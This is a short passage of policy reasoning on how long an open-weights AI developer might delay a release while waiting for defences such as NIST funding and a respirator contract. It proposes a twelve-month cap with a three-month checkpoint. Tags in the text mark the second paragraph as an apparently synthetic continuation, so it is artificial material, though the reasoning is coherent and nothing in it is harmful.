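A developer that waits for a milestone could wait indefinitely if Congress doesn't fund NIST. Waiting would also give opponents of open weights a reason to keep a defence unfinished, and rivals would be more likely to publish first. The developer could limit the wait by setting a maximum delay, such as twelve months, and releasing earlier if the defences are ready.

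A twelve-month delay would be more useful if the developer checked after three months whether NIST has received its funding and the government has signed a respirator contract. If both have happened, the remaining nine months are likely to improve protection. If neither has, waiting may still postpone an attack, but the developer can no longer justify the delay as time to build those defences.
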